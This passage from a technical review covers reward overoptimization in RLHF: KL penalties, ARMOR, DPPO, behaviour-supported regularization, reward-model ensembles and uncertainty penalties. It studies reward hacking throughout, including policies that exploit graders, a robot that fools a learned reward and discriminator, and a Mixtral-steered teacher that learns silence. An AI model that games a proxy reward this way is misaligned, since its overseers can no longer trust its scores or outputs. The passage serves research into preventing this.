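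The gradient penalty made a bigger difference when the reward was easy to exploit. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded answers to grade-school maths problems and was given the correct answer to each. Without a penalty, a policy of the same size learned to exploit the grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

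Flatness is an indirect sign of accuracy, though. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward model could be flat and wrong. For example, a reward model that slightly raises the score for every extra sentence would have no sharp peaks, but it would still favour answers that are much too long. The gradient penalty also doesn't reward variety directly, so it is mainly a candidate for controlling reward-model reliability.

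### ARMOR and the limits of a stronger penalty

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent excessive drift with a stronger penalty, using mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was about to decline. They then continued training from that best checkpoint and used it as the reference model.

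With no penalty, accuracy on AIME fell even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Reverse-KL penalties with β of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A β of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less. The policy stayed close to text to which the reference assigns high probability, but it stopped producing some of the solutions the reference used to produce. Losing those solutions adds little to the reverse KL, as the log(1/f) rule implies. Huang and colleagues argue that the policy settled on shortcuts that worked for the training problems and lost methods that generalize better.

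ARMOR replaces the penalty with correct answers sampled from the reference. For each problem, the training code adds one such answer, called an anchor, to the group of answers from the current policy. This keeps older solutions in the training data even after the policy has nearly stopped producing them. The code skips problems for which the reference produces no correct answer, so the policy doesn't train on them.

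ARMOR also changes the clipping. The usual ratio compares the current policy with the old one, but ARMOR first mixes the reference into both. Suppose the old policy gives a token a probability of 1%, the reference gives it 20%, and the mixture is 80% policy and 20% reference. With ε = 0.2, updates stop pushing the token's probability up at 1.2% under ordinary clipping and at 2.2% under ARMOR. The policy can therefore recover a forgotten step faster than it can adopt one to which the reference also gives a low probability.

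After 200 more training steps, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose slightly for both models, so the gains did not come from giving up alternative solutions. When Huang and colleagues used only the anchors, training was stable but accuracy levelled off lower, and when they used only the new clipping, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Moving the reference every 80 to 160 steps gave better results than keeping it fixed.

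These results concern overfitting to a set of problems, not errors in a learned reward. With a reward model, nobody could check that an anchor was correct. The anchors would at least resemble the reward model's training data, but they wouldn't stop the rest of the group from containing F. ARMOR is better evidence about preserving solutions, and for that purpose it supports replacing a uniform penalty with something more targeted.

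### Drift from the sampling policy in tool use

Developers of tool-using agents have largely stopped penalizing distance from a reference model, but they still limit drift. Lambert describes a shift towards limiting the gap between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the data. Even with identical weights, the two assign different probabilities because separate programs generate the text and compute the gradients, with small numerical differences between them. Long tasks widen the gap, since the weights may change several times before an agent finishes. In TMax, a recipe for training terminal agents, training was stable below five turns and grew more unstable beyond ten.

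PPO's clipping handles this gap badly. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. Its ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although hardly any probability has moved. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the range, although its probability has changed by 19 percentage points. Their method, DPPO, measures the change in probability directly. It blocks an update only if that change is already too large and the update would increase it.

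In a stability test on 1,460 maths problems that the starting model could already solve at least sometimes, methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates. Methods that measured the trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training program, instead of those the sampler had used, also collapsed. At most 0.5% of updates caused the instability. These were updates on wrong answers that cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points, for example from 90% to below 40%. Blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

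Clipping also affects exploration, because it mostly restricts rare tokens. Qi and colleagues got the best results when they removed both the upper and lower limits for tokens with probabilities below 10%. When they removed only the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. When they removed only the lower limit, learning sped up at first, but then entropy collapsed.

With a learned reward model, the restriction on rare tokens may have a benefit that these maths experiments can't show, because it slows the growth of unusual text that the reward model may overrate. When Qi and colleagues ran DPPO against a learned reward model, the score rose faster and further than with GRPO. That score is the proxy reward, so a faster rise could mean better responses or faster overoptimization. One of the models won 81% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, which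 suggests that at least part of the gain came from better responses.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also use DPPO in *TMax*. They report that runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and that making the software environment more reliable could extend stable training to 1,000. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), a mask such as DPPO's stops a token outside the trust region from moving further away but does nothing to bring it back. The paper's alternative, DRPO, weakens updates that move the policy away from the sampler and strengthens those that move it closer.

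None of these limits makes the reward more accurate. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to inspect their automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. They repaired the tasks and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on each version. Accuracy on a set of terminal tasks was 59.8% with the original checks and 65.6% with the repaired ones.

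## Choosing the reference: which model or data to stay close to

Developers measure drift from the supervised model because they expect the reward model to be accurate on that model's responses. That expectation is safe only if the reward model was trained on such responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which the supervised model generates both responses in each preference pair. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the reward model's loss doesn't require this, so the pairs can come from any model. However, pairs from models close to the intended policy make the reward model more reliable on the responses it will score during policy training.

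Developers often train reward models on other models' responses. In Nvidia's post-training recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the reward model was trained on 82,000 pairs of responses. Roughly 36,000 paired a good response from one version of DeepSeek-V3 with a deliberately bad one from a stronger version. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model.

Tang and colleagues proved a chi-squared bound that depends on the policy's distance from the reward model's training data. They can state it in terms of distance from the reference only because they assume that the reference, which may be a mixture of models, produced those data.

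### Two errors from one wrong reference

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. G is a plain answer, H is a fuller and better one that other models often write, and J cites a source that doesn't exist. The supervised model writes G 79.9% of the time, H 0.1% and J 20%. The reward model was trained on comparisons in which G and H appeared equally often and J never appeared. It correctly scores G at 1.0 and H at 1.5, but it also scores J at 1.5, although J's true reward is −1.

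| Policy | KL from supervised model (nats) | KL from reward model's data (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes H | 6.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Always writes J | 1.6 | Infinite | −1 |

A limit of 2 nats from the supervised model rules out the good policy, even though the reward model scores it correctly, and permits the bad one. With an ordinary KL penalty and β = 0.2, J rises from 20% to 75% of the output, while H reaches only 0.4%. The average true reward falls from 0.60 to −0.50. Changing β doesn't help much, because H and J have the same score, so J stays 200 times as common as H at every setting. If the penalty measured distance from the reward model's data instead, H would make up 92% of the output, J would make up none, and the average true reward would be 1.46.

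However, a model of the reward data is a poor reference in other ways. Half of the responses in the comparison pairs lost, and some developers make bad responses on purpose. Staying close to that mixture would pull the policy towards text that the reward model correctly scores low. To judge whether a score is reliable, a developer needs to know whether the comparisons covered that kind of response, but needs little detail about how common it was.

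### Behavior-supported regularization

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, based a penalty on this distinction. Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a score. Dai, Chen and colleagues kept both outputs and trained the next-token output on the responses in the comparison data, so the same network scores a response and estimates how likely each of its tokens would be in that data. A token counts as supported if that probability is above one in 10,000, and a response counts as supported if all its tokens are.

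To check whether this separates reliable scores from unreliable ones, they paired each of a set of responses that PPO produced during training with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was smaller in two repeat runs, at 9 and 16 points. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

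Their algorithm, BSPO, changes how PPO trains its critic, a network that predicts the eventual reward from a partly written response. After an unsupported token, BSPO replaces the critic's training target with −15, which is below any value a real response could have. After a supported token, it leaves the target unchanged. Suppose a supported continuation leads to a score of 1 and an unsupported one leads to an inflated score of 4. Ordinary PPO favours the unsupported continuation, but BSPO values it at −15 and still values the supported one at 1. A KL penalty would instead lower the value of either continuation if the policy made it more likely than the reference does. For an idealized version of BSPO, Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

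In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 pairs, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. The proxies had 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. With all three, gold reward kept rising under BSPO and ended higher than with PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on proxy reward, or ensembles of four reward models. Most of these alternatives overoptimized. BSPO also remained stable at KL divergences beyond the point where KL-penalized policies began to decline, as the example with G, H and J would suggest.

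A second test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback preferences, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| Training | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test had no separate KL baseline, so the evidence that BSPO beats a KL penalty comes from the gold-model runs alone.

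The threshold doesn't matter very much. Values between one in 10,000 and one in a million worked well, while learning was slower at one in a thousand and one in 10 million. A more basic limitation is that BSPO tests tokens one at a time, so an answer that adds one plausible sentence after another can pass at every token and still be longer than anything in the comparisons. That didn't happen in these runs, where PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length but BSPO's did not. The support check also does nothing to encourage variety among supported responses, but the published algorithm keeps an ordinary KL term beside it, which could do so.

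*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with the mismatch by retraining the reward model several times during policy training, each time giving more weight to the old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's. The method reached a higher final reward than PPO without new labels. It couldn't correct the score of J, though, because none of the comparisons it reweights includes J.

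### A learned penalty that the policy exploited

BSPO depends on a learned model to recognize unfamiliar text, and a policy might exploit that model as it exploits a reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

Reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks were right on 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons. But robots trained on these rewards succeeded in only 10% of attempts to reach a target and 1% of attempts to scratch an itch, compared with 83% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward. In the third task, a robot had to feed a patient, and nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which kept shrinking as the spoon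 passed behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then tried to keep the robot's behaviour close to the reward model's data. They trained a discriminator to distinguish behaviour in the comparisons from behaviour produced by reinforcement learning, and used its output to estimate a KL penalty. They tried four penalty strengths, and none helped. The robot found behaviour that scored well on both the reward model and the discriminator, and its true performance became even worse.

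The discriminator stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could move to behaviour the discriminator hadn't been trained on. The form of the penalty may have made this worse, because its estimate uses the discriminator's log-odds, and when these fall below zero the penalty becomes a bonus. BSPO offers less to exploit, because a token that wrongly passes its check escapes the penalty but earns no bonus. Laidlaw and colleagues' discriminators did improve true reward, so a discriminator-based penalty can work.

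### When the reference is an imitation

The usual reference has a similar weakness, since it is also a learned model. Supervised training teaches it to imitate people, but a developer who cares about safety wants the policy to stay close to how people actually behave. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the imitating model doesn't ensure this.

A policy can stay close to a good imitator of a trusted person and still be far from the person, because KL divergences don't combine like ordinary distances. Suppose the person never takes a certain harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, which is excellent by the usual measure. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person. Supervised training limits the person's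 divergence from the imitator, and the KL penalty limits the policy's divergence from the imitator, but neither limits the policy's divergence from the person.

A careful imitator has good reason to give such actions some probability. If the person has never faced a situation, the data can't show what the person would refuse to do in it. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could be generating the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Informally, once something unprecedented has happened, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward for the rest of its life while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The argument runs as follows:

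1. Take any program that fits the person's past actions. Build a twin that acts identically until a particular event occurs and maximizes the reward from then on.
2. The twin needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward behaviour.
3. Until the event occurs, the program and its twin make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The twins together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.
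4. Afterwards, a policy that maximizes reward does exactly what the twins predict. Its KL divergence from the imitator can't exceed Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

The safe KL limit does not depend on how safely the person behaves. More data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and the paper that proves the theorem shows that this increase is extremely slow. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, which is plausible when the reward is a flawed proxy.

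No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student. A separate classifier rewarded the policy for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference, and the policy's architecture limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

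The policy, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Starting this pattern used most of the KL budget. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL. With a 20-nat budget, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

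By the log(1/f) rule, a policy could adopt this behaviour with a KL of 10 nats if one in 22,000 of Mixtral's conversations showed it. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that so many real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, and they infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, even though the average KL per token was lower. A small KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a long response or an agent's long task is close to the reference.

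The experiment confirms that a policy can steer a predictive model into a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem depends on. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is also far from catastrophic.

A pessimistic imitator could restore the guarantee. It considers all the leading explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives an action 30% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. With high probability the true explanation is among the leading ones, and a policy close to this imitator must then be at least as close to the person. When explanations disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how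 to build a practical version for language models, and a working one would also hold the agent back from useful behaviour that no person has shown.

### When the reference is too certain

Neural networks can make the opposite mistake and become most certain where they have no data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots that learned from a correct reward with a KL penalty towards a policy cloned from expert demonstrations. In each situation, the cloned policy gives a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². If the trained policy's mean is μ, the KL divergence includes the term

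$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

If the means differ by 0.5, reducing the variance from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this term from 1.25 to 125 nats. The cloned networks' variance shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, so the penalty was strongest where the reference's most likely action had little basis in the data.

Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing the reference's mean and changing only its variance. Smaller variances produced exploding gradients and poor or unstable learning. They then replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. On a door-opening task where all references had the same mean, the success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with variances from neural networks, even with ensembles and a minimum variance of about 0.01.

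The remedy here is a reference that stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, which is the same property that makes the Bayesian imitator unsafe. The results differ because the robots' reward was correct, so freedom in new situations let them explore and learn. When the reward is flawed, that freedom lets a policy exploit the flaws. A developer therefore needs to know how reliable the reward is in unfamiliar situations before deciding how uncertain the reference should be there. The numbers from the robot results don't carry over to language models, which choose among discrete tokens.

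### Stronger references in DPO

A reference can also be familiar and well calibrated but not very good. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how much this hurts performance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with different values of β, using the supervised model as the reference. The last two columns of the table show how often the implied reward (β times the log density ratio) and the policy's probabilities favoured the better response in held-out pairs.

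| β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Implied reward correct | Policy's probabilities correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 7.57 | | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The supervised model, which served as the reference, gave the worse response a higher probability more than half the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting, DPO had learned which response was better in most pairs, but the reference's probabilities still cancelled much of this in the policy's probabilities. Lowering β weakened the penalty and reduced the reference's influence, but at 0.005 a few tokens' probabilities had changed drastically and quality fell. A second model, based on Llama 2, did best at β = 0.02 and broke down completely at 0.005.

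A more capable reference model might help if the supervised model holds the policy back. Liu and colleagues tried two such models and found that a stronger reference helped only when it was compatible with the model being trained. They attribute compatibility to similar architectures or pretraining data, and found that the models did not need to share a tokenizer. Reference-free versions of the objective did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β in their controlled comparison.

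These experiments show how the reference affects quality, but because DPO has no separate reward model, they can't show whether a different reference would keep a policy's outputs within the range of a reward model's training data.

### Restricting the prompts

Changing the reference can't help with a prompt unlike any in the reward model's data. BSPO has the same problem, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, since such a prompt may have no supported response. Tang and colleagues separate this source of error by splitting their multiplier on reward-model error into a factor for the policy and a factor for the prompts:

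$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

ρ(x) is how often a prompt occurs when the policy is in use, and ρ_label(x) is how often it occurs in the reward model's data. Suppose maths questions make up 10% of use but 0.1% of the comparisons, and the mix of prompts is otherwise the same. The factor is then about 3.3, so the limit on the average error more than triples even if the policy hasn't changed at all.

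During training, a developer can control this factor by choosing the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts outside the reward model's data often made RLHF unstable or made it collapse, so for *Nemotron-Cascade* they used only prompts from the reward model's comparisons. They also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, since later stages of training covered those subjects with rule-based checks. In early experiments, keeping the maths prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

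They ran this RLHF stage with no KL penalty. Most other large runs without one used verifiable rewards, so this run is better evidence that training against a learned reward model can also work without the penalty. But the recipe had other safeguards. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues report that larger reward models handle unfamiliar responses better. They also updated the policy only once per batch, which they credit with keeping training stable and slowing the loss of entropy.

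Restricting the prompts limits errors during training, but users will later ask about subjects that RLHF left out. What the policy learned from familiar prompts will also affect its answers on those subjects, even though no reward model scored those answers.

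## Penalizing the reward model's uncertainty directly

Keeping the policy near familiar prompts and text is an indirect way to avoid reward-model errors. A developer can instead estimate the uncertainty in the reward model's score for each response and lower the score where uncertainty is high. Two responses equally far from the reference can then receive different penalties. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a KL penalty doesn't address reward-model errors directly, and that it restricts the policy even where good evidence suggests that moving away would help.

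Suppose the usual answer D, the sound alternative E and the odd response F have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 2.0. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, F makes up 97% of the output. If an uncertainty estimate is near zero for D and E but 3 for F, and training subtracts half the estimate from each reward, F's score drops to 0.5 and its share to less than 0.001%, while the odds of D relative to E stay the same. The developer can therefore suppress F without raising β.

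The uncertainty estimate has to reflect how little training data the reward model had on similar responses. Predictions can also be uncertain because people disagree about a response, and more labels won't change that. According to the survey in *RewardUQ* (2026), some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each response, and the variance captures the noise in people's judgements. Penalizing that variance would count against any contested response, even if the training data contained many like it. The most common way to detect unfamiliar responses is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ.

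### Combining five scores

Such a group of reward models is an ensemble. Its members usually learn from the same comparisons with different random seeds, so they tend to agree on responses like those in the data and may disagree elsewhere. The developer needs a rule that turns the scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalized: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

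Suppose four of five reward models score a response 2 and the fifth scores it −3. A second response gets 5 from one model and 0 from the other four. Both responses have a mean score of 1 and a variance of 4. A third, familiar response gets 0.8 from every model.

| Rule | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | −3 | 0 | 0.8 |
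| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Under the mean rule, both disputed responses score higher than the familiar one, so a single model with a large error can mislead the policy. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune. But under this rule, one model's mistakenly low score is enough to give a good response a low reward. The variance penalty treats unusually high and unusually low scores alike, so in the second column the penalized reward is, oddly, lower than any of the five scores.

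Combining scores also requires a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't set one, so each model can add its own constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. If one model's scores were all 10 points lower than the others', the worst-case rule would use only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by training the reward models with a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards the same centre.

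### Ensembles with noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of these rules on language models. Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The supervised model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model chose the better one. Since human labelers often disagree, Coste and colleagues also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

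The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models had a final gold score about 30% higher than the single-model average, and about 75% higher when labels were noisy. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization with or without label noise, but the mean rule did overoptimize with noisy labels.

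PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 0.2, twenty times as strong, and the gold reward fell considerably.

The reward models' disagreement during PPO suggests why the ensembles helped. With noisy labels, training on the mean score raised the variance among the five models' scores about 2.5-fold, so the policy was moving towards responses that some of them overrated. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%.

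This is good evidence that an uncertainty penalty can replace much of what the KL penalty does for reliability. The result is more impressive because the supervised model wrote the reward model's training responses, so the KL penalty was measuring distance from the right data. The experiment provides little evidence about variety, since its main measure was gold reward. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.2 to 0.01 also weakens the incentive for entropy, and the variance penalty doesn't make up for that loss.

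### Low-rank ensembles and the cost to exploration

Five full reward models take up a lot of memory, and each has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one shared network with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this method reached about the same gold reward as three separate models and needed one pass through the comparisons instead of three.

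A middle option uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small correction to its weights. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so each ensemble member adds few parameters. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that differ only in their output layers.

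Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. They therefore stacked the members' A matrices and rewarded a high nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values. If every member learned the same matrix, the stack would have no more independent directions than one member, and its nuclear norm would be low relative to its overall size. With this change, uncertainty rose gradually as the policy drifted. In the ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose sharply early on and then couldn't be used to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

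Their training objective gives the two penalties separate coefficients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta_1\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta_2\,u(x,y)\Big]$$

Here r is the ensemble's mean score and u is the standard deviation of its members' scores. Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL term is weak where it is needed. Suppose the policy samples a bad response that it is half as likely to produce as the reference model is. The log density ratio is then −0.69, so the KL penalty on that sample becomes a small bonus, even if the response is very unfamiliar to the reward model. The uncertainty term doesn't depend on that ratio.

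In the summarization experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the ensemble's mean score clearly overoptimized, even with the diverse ensemble. Adding the uncertainty penalty stopped this and raised the gold reward. It also lowered the proxy reward, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty limited the policy's exploration of unfamiliar responses, both good and bad. One limitation they list is excessive caution towards good responses just outside the familiar range.

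The penalty can greatly reduce the true reward if it suppresses a good response. If F had a true reward of 2.0, cutting its share to almost nothing would lower the average true reward from about 1.97 to 0.98. The uncertainty estimate is the same whether F is brilliant or nonsensical, and the only way to find out is to have someone judge it. Uncertainty is therefore also a reason to try a response and get it labelled.

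### Uncertainty from the last layer

One trained reward model can provide an uncertainty estimate without an ensemble. Its last layer turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and multiplies them by weights φ to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume that the embeddings are sound and that the main uncertainty is in the weights, which depend on the preference data. They estimate it as

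$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_j e_j e_j^{\top}$$

where the sum covers every response in the comparison data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the width of the confidence region. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, c is 1, and the data contain 999 responses with the embedding (1, 0). M then has 1,000 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.03b, while one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b, about 32 times as much. The code inverts M once, so each estimate is cheap.

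In a test where the policies and reward models had 7 billion parameters and the gold model had 13 billion, this estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with roughly the same total size, tracked the gap less well on Reddit summaries, and adding two more models didn't help.

Their training method, AdvPO, applies the uncertainty to the policy's average instead of to each response. It looks for the weights within the confidence region that make the policy look worst compared with a set of acceptable reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst weights lower the policy's estimated advantage by

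$$b\,\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}$$

and AdvPO subtracts this amount once, alongside an ordinary KL penalty. Leaving the reference responses aside, suppose a policy splits its output evenly between responses at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Penalizing each response separately costs b on average. The average embedding is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing. This makes sense because any error in the second weight that overrates one of these responses underrates the other by the same amount.

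The next table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost on dialogue and Reddit summaries, as judged by GPT-4 and human labelers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
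| Ensemble penalty on each response | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but good reference responses account for much of its lead on summaries. The second row is the fairest test of the uncertainty correction on summaries because both methods used reference responses. In that row, the lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. The estimate also fails if the network gives a nonsensical response the same embedding as a good one, because U will be low and the score will be wrong.

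### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, variance-penalized and worst-case rules from a single expression. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, for example five equally likely ensemble scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but has to pay a KL cost for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

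$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The solution uses the same method as the optimal policy did. Let C be the average of e^{−r/β} under p, and let Q* = p e^{−r/β}/C, which shifts p towards low rewards. Solving this definition for r gives r = β(log p − log Q* − log C). Putting that into the total leaves β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log C, which is lowest when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore

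$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The three rules follow from the size of β:

- When β is large, r/β is small, and expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives approximately μ − σ²/(2β), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance. This is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the reward is normally distributed.
- As β grows without limit, the variance term vanishes and only the mean remains.
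- As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average of e^{−r/β}. With k scores and a single lowest one, the effective reward approaches that score plus β log k, and the second part shrinks to nothing.

The five-score examples show how quickly the exact formula and the variance approximation separate:

| β | Exact: 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | Exact: 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Mean − variance/(2β), either set |
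|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | 0.02 | −19.00 |

Unlike the variance rule, the exact formula penalizes one very low score much more than one very high score, and its result is never below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%. But at β values common in RLHF, the approximation can produce results like the −19 in the table, which the exact formula could not give for any distribution over those five scores.

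Each reward model, used alone, would multiply a response's reference probability by e^{r/β} before renormalization. Averaging the scores corresponds to taking the geometric mean of these factors. The effective reward given by the formula corresponds to their harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the models disagree. The Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty leads instead to the arithmetic mean, which is higher when they disagree, so under that interpretation uncertainty raises a response's reward. Pessimism is therefore an additional choice made to guard against errors, and does not follow from treating the reference as a prior.

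### One β for distance and for caution

In this formula, β sets how cautious the policy is about uncertain rewards as well as how far it may move from the reference. With a normally distributed reward, the optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by

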